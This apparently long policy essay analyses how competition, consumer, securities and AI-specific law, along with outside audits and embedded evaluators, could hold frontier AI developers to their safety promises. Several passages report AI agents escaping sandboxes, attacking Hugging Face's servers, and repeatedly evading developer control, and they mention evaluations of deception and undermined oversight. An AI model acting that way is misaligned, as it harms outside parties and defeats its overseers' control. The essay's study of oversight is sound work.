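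Guidance would probably be enough for work on technical threats and common tests, because the law already tolerates most of it. Guidance can't do much for a joint slowdown, which developers could attempt safely only under a statute. Congress would then have to choose between setting the pace itself and exempting companies so they can set it. An exemption is quicker, but it leaves Birch subject to a private agreement it may never have seen.

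### Extra duties for the stronger company

An exemption would relax the law for companies that cooperate. Two older doctrines instead place extra duties on a company because of its power over others.

A technical standard such as Wi-Fi may include a patented technique that nobody can avoid using. Before the standards body adopts it, the patent's owner typically promises to license it to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Without that promise, the owner could wait until every manufacturer depended on the standard and then raise the price of a license.

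The same thing could happen with a safety test. Suppose an independent lab offers a test as good as Alder's for $1 million a year. While SAFA is still choosing between them, Alder can't charge much more than that. Once SAFA accepts only Alder's test, Birch has to buy it or leave the market. If Birch expects to earn $15 million a year before paying for the test, Alder could demand nearly all of it.

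FRAND promises are vague about price, but courts can enforce them. Motorola asked Microsoft for patent royalties that Microsoft estimated at more than $4 billion a year. In 2013, an American judge set the fair amount at about $1.8 million.

The other doctrine comes from European Union law. Michelin's Dutch subsidiary held roughly 60% of the market for new replacement tyres for trucks and buses. It gave dealers discounts that depended on meeting individual yearly sales targets, which made them reluctant to switch to another brand. In 1983, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these discounts were an abuse. It held that a dominant company, however it became dominant, has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. This can make it illegal for a dominant company to offer a discount that would be harmless from a small one.

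American law imposes much less on a dominant company, which is usually free to refuse to deal with its competitors. Courts can order access after finding a violation, as a judge did in September when she required Google to connect its advertising tools to an open industry system. But that order came more than a year after the ruling that Google had broken the law, and AI developers would release several generations of models in that time.

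No AI developer obviously holds a dominant position in the European sense, given how often the lead changes, but one might dominate a narrower market. If regulators accept only Alder's test, Alder controls the entire supply of something its competitors must have, even if its own model ranks third. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Google could be abusing its dominance by refusing to make its Android Auto platform work with another company's app. The Court was stricter because Google had built the platform for others to use, and much the same would be true of Alder's test once Alder had offered it to the industry.

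An equivalent duty for AI could begin with a promise that Alder makes before SAFA adopts its test:

- Birch can use the test at a price close to the cost of running it.
- Birch gets each new version on the same day as Alder's own product teams.
- SAFA accepts any other test that detects the same danger equally well.
- Alder can't withdraw the test without long notice, and the promise also binds any company that later buys it.

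Full open access would defeat the purpose of tests whose questions must stay secret. For those tests, Birch needs an equal right to have its model examined, an explanation if it fails, and a way to appeal. Alder would also have to give up its access, because its engineers wrote the original questions and could use them to prepare its next model. An independent laboratory could write replacements and keep them from both companies.

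## Laws that hold the largest developers to their word

Competition law can stop Alder from using its safety test to shut out Birch, but it doesn't make Alder keep its own safety promises. Two other kinds of law can. Consumer protection law treats some broken promises as deception, and newer AI laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

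The FTC can sue companies over deceptive practices, and most American states have similar laws. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose Alder's website says that outside experts test every model before release, and a bank signs a contract partly for that reason. Alder then releases a model that no outsider has tested and leaves the claim on its website. The FTC would have a strong case, because the claim is specific, untrue and important to the bank.

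A promise about the future is harder to enforce. If Alder says in January that outsiders will test next year's model and changes its mind in June, the statement wasn't false when Alder made it. The FTC would have to show that Alder never meant to keep the promise, or kept repeating it after changing its plans.

Even if the FTC clearly wins, the company may pay little at first, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead it gets an order, often through a settlement, and seeks fines if the company breaks it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. Dozens of AI models could take the lead in turn during a delay that long.

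A company can avoid liability altogether by wording its commitments carefully. xAI's safety policy lists procedures that the company "may utilize," so skipping one doesn't make the policy false. Courts also tend to dismiss vague praise as "puffery" that no sensible customer relies on. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as writing that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity," a statement that would be hard to prove false.

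A company can also avoid breaking its policy by changing it first. The FTC has limited this for privacy policies. In 2004, it settled charges against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data, rewrote the promise, and then rented out data it had already collected. Those customers had provided their data in reliance on the old promise. A safety policy rarely involves such an exchange. If Alder openly raises its limit for hacking skill, new customers know what they are buying, and the people whose computers its model might attack were never customers.

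Deception law gives developers a reason to promise little, because a company that publishes nothing about its safety testing is harder to sue than one that publishes a detailed policy and fails to follow part of it.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is now testing how far this kind of law reaches. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and he subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16.

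The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's assurances with its alleged conduct:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state says happened |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
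| Its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, were strong enough to contain its models | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out protections that its public models have, and broke its own internal policies |

The first two assurances are specific enough for a court to check. The third is weaker, since people can disagree about which safeguards are appropriate. OpenAI could also argue that a sandbox can fail even if no one lied about it. But California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove intent. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, which should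 also help the state.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's own statement to the attorney general's office that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, in the International Business Times UK, points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it details of all the incidents.

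OpenAI denies stonewalling. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesman said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, which gives OpenAI's complaint some support. But a deception case also depends on what each company told the public.

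OpenAI may also argue that posts about its research are not advertising and deserve stronger free-speech protection. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar defence. Nike had answered critics of its overseas factories with press releases and letters, and the court treated these as commercial speech because they described Nike's own operations and could influence buyers. OpenAI's statements about its sandboxes look fairly similar, although buyers may care more about how a factory treats its workers than about where OpenAI tests an unreleased model.

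The state's second claim could succeed even against a developer that had promised nothing. California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people, and that the danger outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. To accept this claim, the court would have to stretch an old doctrine, best known from cases about pollution and blocked roads, to cover a risk that has mostly not yet caused widespread harm.

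### What the state could win

California wants a court order to stop the conduct, the return of the money OpenAI gained through it, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 violations and held both defendants responsible for each, the penalties would total $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

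The court could count violations differently. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, with each of its many misleading communications counted as a separate violation. If a misleading statement to each of a million users counted separately, OpenAI's maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

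A court order may matter more than any money OpenAI has to pay. In Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its agents better. He adds that the state's demands for evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public might never see that account if the case settles before trial.

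Any order would bind only OpenAI. Its competitors could take it as a warning, but they could also keep testing as before while OpenAI waits for a court's approval. That would be odd if OpenAI's spokesman is right that every major lab has the same problem.

Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reports. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks while marketing it to the public, including children. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At least eight states have brought cases about harm to ChatGPT's users. Those cases fit consumer protection law better than California's does, because the people allegedly harmed used the product.

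### The federal probe

The FTC is conducting a broader investigation and has demanded documents from both Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer, and the subpoenas followed in October. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

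The FTC is asking for records of safety incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Together, these would let its lawyers compare what the companies did with what they told customers. The agency also plans to question top executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

The FTC could also bring a case without showing that a developer broke a promise, because it has authority over unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. It has used its authority over unfair practices against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the harm. A leak of ChatGPT conversations would easily meet this test. An attack on another company's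 servers fits less well unless it also harms that company's users.

Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the agents hack someone. But he sits on a White House AI task force that, in Engadget's view, is aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation. Myrow notes that investigations like this one can take years.

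### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's public share sale made its safety statements subject to securities law, which can be stricter than consumer law. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses if the offering documents contained an untrue statement of an important fact or left out a fact needed to make the documents not misleading. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

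Suppose Alder sells 100 million shares at $50 each, and its prospectus says that outsiders test every model before release. Investors then learn that Alder released two models without outside testing, and the price falls to $45. Alder could owe up to $500 million, which is far more than most consumer protection penalties. It would owe less if it could prove that part of the fall had another cause.

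Listed companies usually get some legal protection for forecasts and plans published with proper warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so a company takes more risk describing its safety plans in its first prospectus than describing them a year later. Investors who sue over later statements usually also have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

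The word "may" protects a developer less in statements to investors than in a safety policy. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing a data security problem as only a possibility after it had found one in its Google+ network. A developer whose agents have already broken into someone else's system would likewise be unwise to tell investors only that this could happen.

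However, securities law compensates investors for losses on their shares, not the public for being put in danger. If Alder skipped a safety test, beat its competitors to market and saw its share price rise, its shareholders would have no loss to recover. The law also affects the leading developers unequally. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta have to file regular public reports. OpenAI is still private, so it tells the public much less, though it can be sued for misleading its investors.

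### Laws that require a framework

Consumer and securities law mostly punish companies for statements they chose to make. California, New York and the European Union have gone further by requiring large developers to describe their safety practices.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Those that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same two thresholds for the main duties | Those whose models pose "systemic risk," which the law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations; no revenue threshold |
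| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | A summary of training data; under the code, also summaries of safety documents where these help to manage risk |
| May they rewrite their framework? | Yes, but they must publish a material change and their reasons within 30 days | Yes, under a similar rule | Yes, but they must send the new version to the EU's AI Office, and the Act's own duties still apply |
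| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework or to mislead the public about whether it is complying. The first known dispute came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

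OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous," Fortune reported. It argued that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances, so a company with an ambiguous framework has a ready defence and may be safer from the law than one that writes its rules precisely.

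California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, and the attorney general based his November suit on much older laws. This may be partly because SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming but did not cause harm on that scale.

### Europe's code and who signed it

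The EU's law sets the basic duties itself rather than letting developers write their own. A company whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice explains how to meet those duties.

Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code, and more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups contributed. The leading developers commented on drafts and met the experts in separate workshops, so they influenced the code but did not decide its contents. Under the code, each signatory writes its own safety framework, an idea the leading developers had already adopted.

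OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, as did smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Refusing to sign the code did not free Meta from the Act. A non-signatory has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and the European Commission has warned that non-signatories may get more requests for information. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing is therefore voluntary, but companies have practical reasons to do it. The Commission has not announced any fine on a frontier developer under these rules.

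Soon after signing the EU code, OpenAI (2025) sent California a letter in August 2025 asking it to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if the developer had signed the code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This would have saved the company from writing similar documents twice. But a federal agreement could be much weaker than the code, and its terms would depend partly on what the developer was willing to accept. California didn't adopt the proposal in that form.

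### When a company sets its own bar

The American laws make Alder follow its framework, but Alder still decides how strict the framework is. Suppose Alder promises not to release any model that scores above 50 on a hacking test, while an equally large competitor, Cedar, sets its limit at 30. Both release models that score 40. Only Cedar has broken the law, although the two models are equally dangerous, and its lawyers will probably advise it to raise its limit.

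Anthropic and OpenAI have each moved their most demanding promises into a separate voluntary document, but some legal limits still apply to those promises. California's suit relies on general assurances, and SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear.

Minimum content rules solve part of the problem. Under SB 53, a framework must cover a list of subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. Alder can't omit the risks from its internal models to avoid embarrassment, but it can describe a weak approach to them and still comply fully.

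Europe's code specifies more of what developers must do. Signatories must consider four dangers: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also set risk tiers, leave a safety margin, and not proceed with a model if its risk is unacceptable. The developer still proposes what risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can reject the proposal because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act, not the developer's framework. How much this helps depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and confidence to argue with Alder's engineers about their own model.

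The fines differ even more than the rules. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost Alder $542 million on yearly revenue of $47 billion. If Alder's framework required that delay and Alder skipped it, California could fine it $1 million, or about eleven minutes of revenue. The maximum European fine would be $1.41 billion, so skipping the delay would lose Alder money on average if the chance of paying that fine were at least 39%. California's law probably deters developers more through embarrassment than through fines, unless the attorney general can count hundreds of violations.

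### The companies below the line

The size thresholds mostly spare small developers, as intended. Birch, with yearly revenue of $200 million, doesn't need to publish a framework in California or New York. If it trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, it must still publish a basic report in California and tell the state about critical safety incidents. But SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so the state would need another law to punish Birch if it failed to publish the report or disclose an incident.

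Birch may also build a dangerous model without crossing either threshold. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example just crosses the European threshold, but would need eight times as much computation to reach the American ones. As training methods improve, a new model of that size could be as good at hacking as one that needed 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a year or two earlier.

The revenue threshold is harder to justify on safety grounds, because revenue has little to do with what a model can do. California sensibly counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so Alder can't avoid the main duties by training its most dangerous model in a small subsidiary. But an independent startup with $2 billion from investors and hardly any sales does avoid them, however capable its model is.

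Europe's law partly remedies this. The Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model doesn't. Birch would then have the same duties as Alder because of what its model can do. But the Commission has to learn about the model first, and a company below every threshold has no duty to report that its model has become good at breaking into computers.

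## Audits and outside verification

A regulator can fine Alder, the hypothetical market leader, for breaking its safety framework only if someone finds out that it did. Most of the evidence is on Alder's servers, and Alder has good reasons to keep some of it secret. An audit lets an outsider examine that evidence and report on it to everyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally, since a model can cause harm before it is released.

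### How a client can weaken its audit

Suppose Alder promises to test every new model for hacking skill and hires an audit firm, Elm, to confirm that it does. Because Alder chooses and pays the auditor, it can talk to several firms and pick the one that asks the fewest difficult questions. Elm knows this and wants Alder to hire it again next year.

The two companies then agree on what Elm will check. A process audit checks whether Alder followed its own rules, such as running the test and recording the score. A substantive audit checks whether the model is safe, and Elm may have to run its own tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) similarly separates assessments that check a developer's own work from those that apply independent methods. If Alder's test is too easy to reveal a dangerous model, Alder can still pass a process audit by running it and recording the score.

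Alder also controls what Elm sees. It might give Elm the finished model but not earlier versions, or a neat set of documents but no time with the engineers who wrote them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

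If the contract lets Alder approve Elm's finished report, Alder can block it. Alder can also keep the conclusions but cut the evidence behind them, so readers can't tell how far to trust the conclusions. If Elm does report a serious fault, Alder may be free to release the model anyway, as it would be under the White House accord.

Birch, Alder's much smaller rival, can try all of this too, but Elm, the auditor, has less to lose by upsetting Birch. Elm may therefore be stricter with Birch than with Alder.

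### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested what happens when the client loses this hold over its auditor. The economists ran it with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and filed a report with the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants paid only about 24,000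 for an audit, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, roughly $900, from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
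- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, often placing it just below the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups, and the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which also had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

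Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on plants that hadn't chosen them. So the new system didn't work simply by bringing in more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the parts support one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and re-measuring a few readings won't help much if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find work. Even under the new system, about 30% of plants filed no audit in either year, much the same as under the old one.

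An AI audit is harder to check than a pollution reading. An engineering college can take another sample from the same pipe with the same equipment, but no instrument measures how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, and plants presumably cleaned up because they expected it to act on honest reports. An AI auditor who reports to a developer's own board has no regulator with comparable power to act on its findings.

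### Random assignment for AI

The closest AI proposal comes from Anthropic, which would itself be subject to it. In its 2026 framework, the company warns that developers may choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Funding could come from the government or a common industry fund.

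Anthropic presents all this as optional. Its framework firmly requires each large developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, which the developer could choose itself. But a regulator could seek a fine or a ban on further releases if the evaluator was unqualified or didn't get enough time or access, so a developer that withheld information from its evaluator would be taking a risk. The framework has no equivalent of Gujarat's surprise visits, in which a second team repeats part of the first team's work.

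Google proposes that developers hire well-established audit firms for yearly process audits. These firms know how to handle confidential material and have reputations to protect. They could probably start soon, because they are used to checking whether companies followed their own procedures. The auditors would get standardised sets of documents, such as model cards, which are developers' own descriptions of their models.

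The plan resembles Gujarat's old system, in which the client chose and paid the auditor. Letting the client fix a fault before the final report is good for safety, but it could hide that Alder had broken its own rules. The report could list both the fault and the repair. Google could also accept random assignment of auditors and keep all its protections for confidential material.

Meta's policy statement does not mention outside audits, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. But Meta has signed the accord, whose signatories agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, as CNA reported.

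The small number of frontier developers makes client-paid audits riskier in AI than in most industries. Suppose Elm has n clients, all worth the same to it. If it reports honestly that Alder failed, it loses one client. If it lies, it keeps Alder, but a second team uncovers the lie with probability q, and then Elm loses all n clients. Honesty pays better when

q × n > 1

At Gujarat's 20% rate of checks, Elm needs more than five clients to be better off telling the truth. A specialist in frontier AI may not find that many. If Alder is worth three times as much to Elm as any other client, the condition becomes q × (n + 2) > 3, and Elm needs more than thirteen. Under random assignment and central payment, Elm loses nothing by reporting unfavorably, so even occasional checks would give it a reason to be honest.

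A random draw needs a large enough pool, however. If only five organisations can audit a frontier model and business ties to Alder rule out three of them, Alder has a 50% chance of guessing its auditor in advance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

No legislature has yet enacted these proposals, but Anthropic and OpenAI have begun acting on their September promises to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access." Amodei wants these evaluators to report incidents and help assess both Anthropic's finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

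Anthropic announced the first results on October 15. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun to get this access and would publish its risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

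METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Evaluators on all three tiers might reasonably call themselves independent, so a reader needs to know which tier a report's evaluator was on.

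The arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic writes that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation directly and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Tom's Guide also writes that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If so, Accenture's fee may be much smaller than the $1 billion The American Conservative reported.

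OpenAI followed on November 16, naming Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in unusual detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
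|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people; Anthropic promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks, from early December |
| What they examine | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Limits on access | Close to an employee's | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees only | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
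| What the company may keep out of the report | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but an important restriction keeps any information about that model out of the public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI foundation's board will get the unredacted version. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and office costs but does not otherwise pay it.

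OpenAI selects which of its employees Apollo's team may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could investigate but couldn't publish the claim based on that remark alone.

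METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR sets its own priorities for the assessment. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. It studies the inner workings of models to help its main audience, OpenAI's researchers, debug training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

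He thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves credit for a voluntary programme, but that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Other critics agree. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

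OpenAI's critics have the stronger argument for now, because an evaluator who sees only what it knew to ask for will probably miss what nobody thought to mention. But OpenAI did make one useful concession by allowing the evaluator to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency." Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This places almost no burden on an honest developer, and it makes a refusal embarrassing.

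Even METR's broader access at Anthropic has practical limits. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell works for a company that does security audits, so he may be inclined to recommend bigger ones, but six people will almost certainly have to leave a lot unread.

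Even nonprofits that cover their own costs need a developer to grant them access. Under the announced terms, Anthropic could not block a damaging METR report, but it could decide not to renew the arrangement unless a law required it to.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

An outside inquiry had already proved useful before any of the embedded programmes began. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR published its report on August 26 and is now looking into Anthropic's own incidents. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes to conduct such inquiries by examining the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

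Because the report was public, OpenAI's competitors could use it. Amodei linked to it in September when he named the incident as one of two reasons to slow down, and he urged every frontier developer to act as though it had happened to them. Without the report, he would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its failure.

METR's title describes a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, which is a narrower subject than how well OpenAI's managers supervised them. The investigation also began with an attack the victim had already noticed. Investigating one incident can't reveal much about the dozens of other losses of control cited in California's complaint.

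Investigators also depend on people inside the company to explain its systems. OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside teams was Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees it later fired. His firing may be unrelated to the inquiry, but investigators with follow-up questions have lost the person who knew where the records were. Korbak has since called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

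### How much confidence an audit can give

Transluce's six-week review and METR's work at Anthropic could both be called outside audits, although they support very different conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell such cases apart. At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. An audit at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company.

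| Level | How close it is | What Brundage and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Possible soon; needs more non-public information and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible | Research and early trials |

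Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best. Birch is seven months behind, so under this scale it would need an audit, though a lighter one than Alder's. Nobody can yet rule out that a determined developer is deceiving its auditor. If Alder keeps a second set of test results on a server that Elm doesn't know about, a clean report from Elm will be wrong even though Elm wrote it in good faith.

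Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. This would be very important for a yearly audit like the one Google proposes. If Alder releases eight models a year, then by the end of the year the audit may describe a model that few customers still use.

Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all gain work if developers had to buy more audits. Their experience is also the reason to take the proposal seriously. They have seen what developers withhold, and they rate today's audits no higher than the lowest level.

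### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. The European Union's code of practice generally requires its signatories to bring in independent evaluators. It excuses a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, which may happen often while qualified evaluators are so few.

Illinois has moved closer to mandatory audits by adding independent verification, as Lehane noted. Anthropic backed the state's SB 315, according to The Decoder. Pielemeier and colleagues report that OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits, so both companies are asking for a duty that would also apply to them. That duty would constrain them tightly only if the law also specified who chooses the auditor and how much the auditor can see.

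Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside verifiers. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. This legal protection would give Birch something valuable in return for the cost of an audit, but it would also make a lenient certifier worth a lot of money to Alder. If the attorney general approved several organisations, Alder could choose the most lenient.

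AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help a bank check whether Elm exists and has a record of complaints. But it wouldn't change who pays Elm, and Gujarat's auditors were unreliable even though they were certified.

### Honest reports on a weak standard

A good audit can establish whether a company did what it said. If Alder claims that outsiders test every model, Elm can ask for the dates and test reports, which should quickly expose a false claim. But an audit can't make up for a promise that was too weak. In the earlier example, Alder and its competitor Cedar released equally dangerous models, but only Cedar broke its own, stricter limit. A perfect process audit would pass Alder and fail Cedar, and Cedar's customers might even switch to Alder because of the report.

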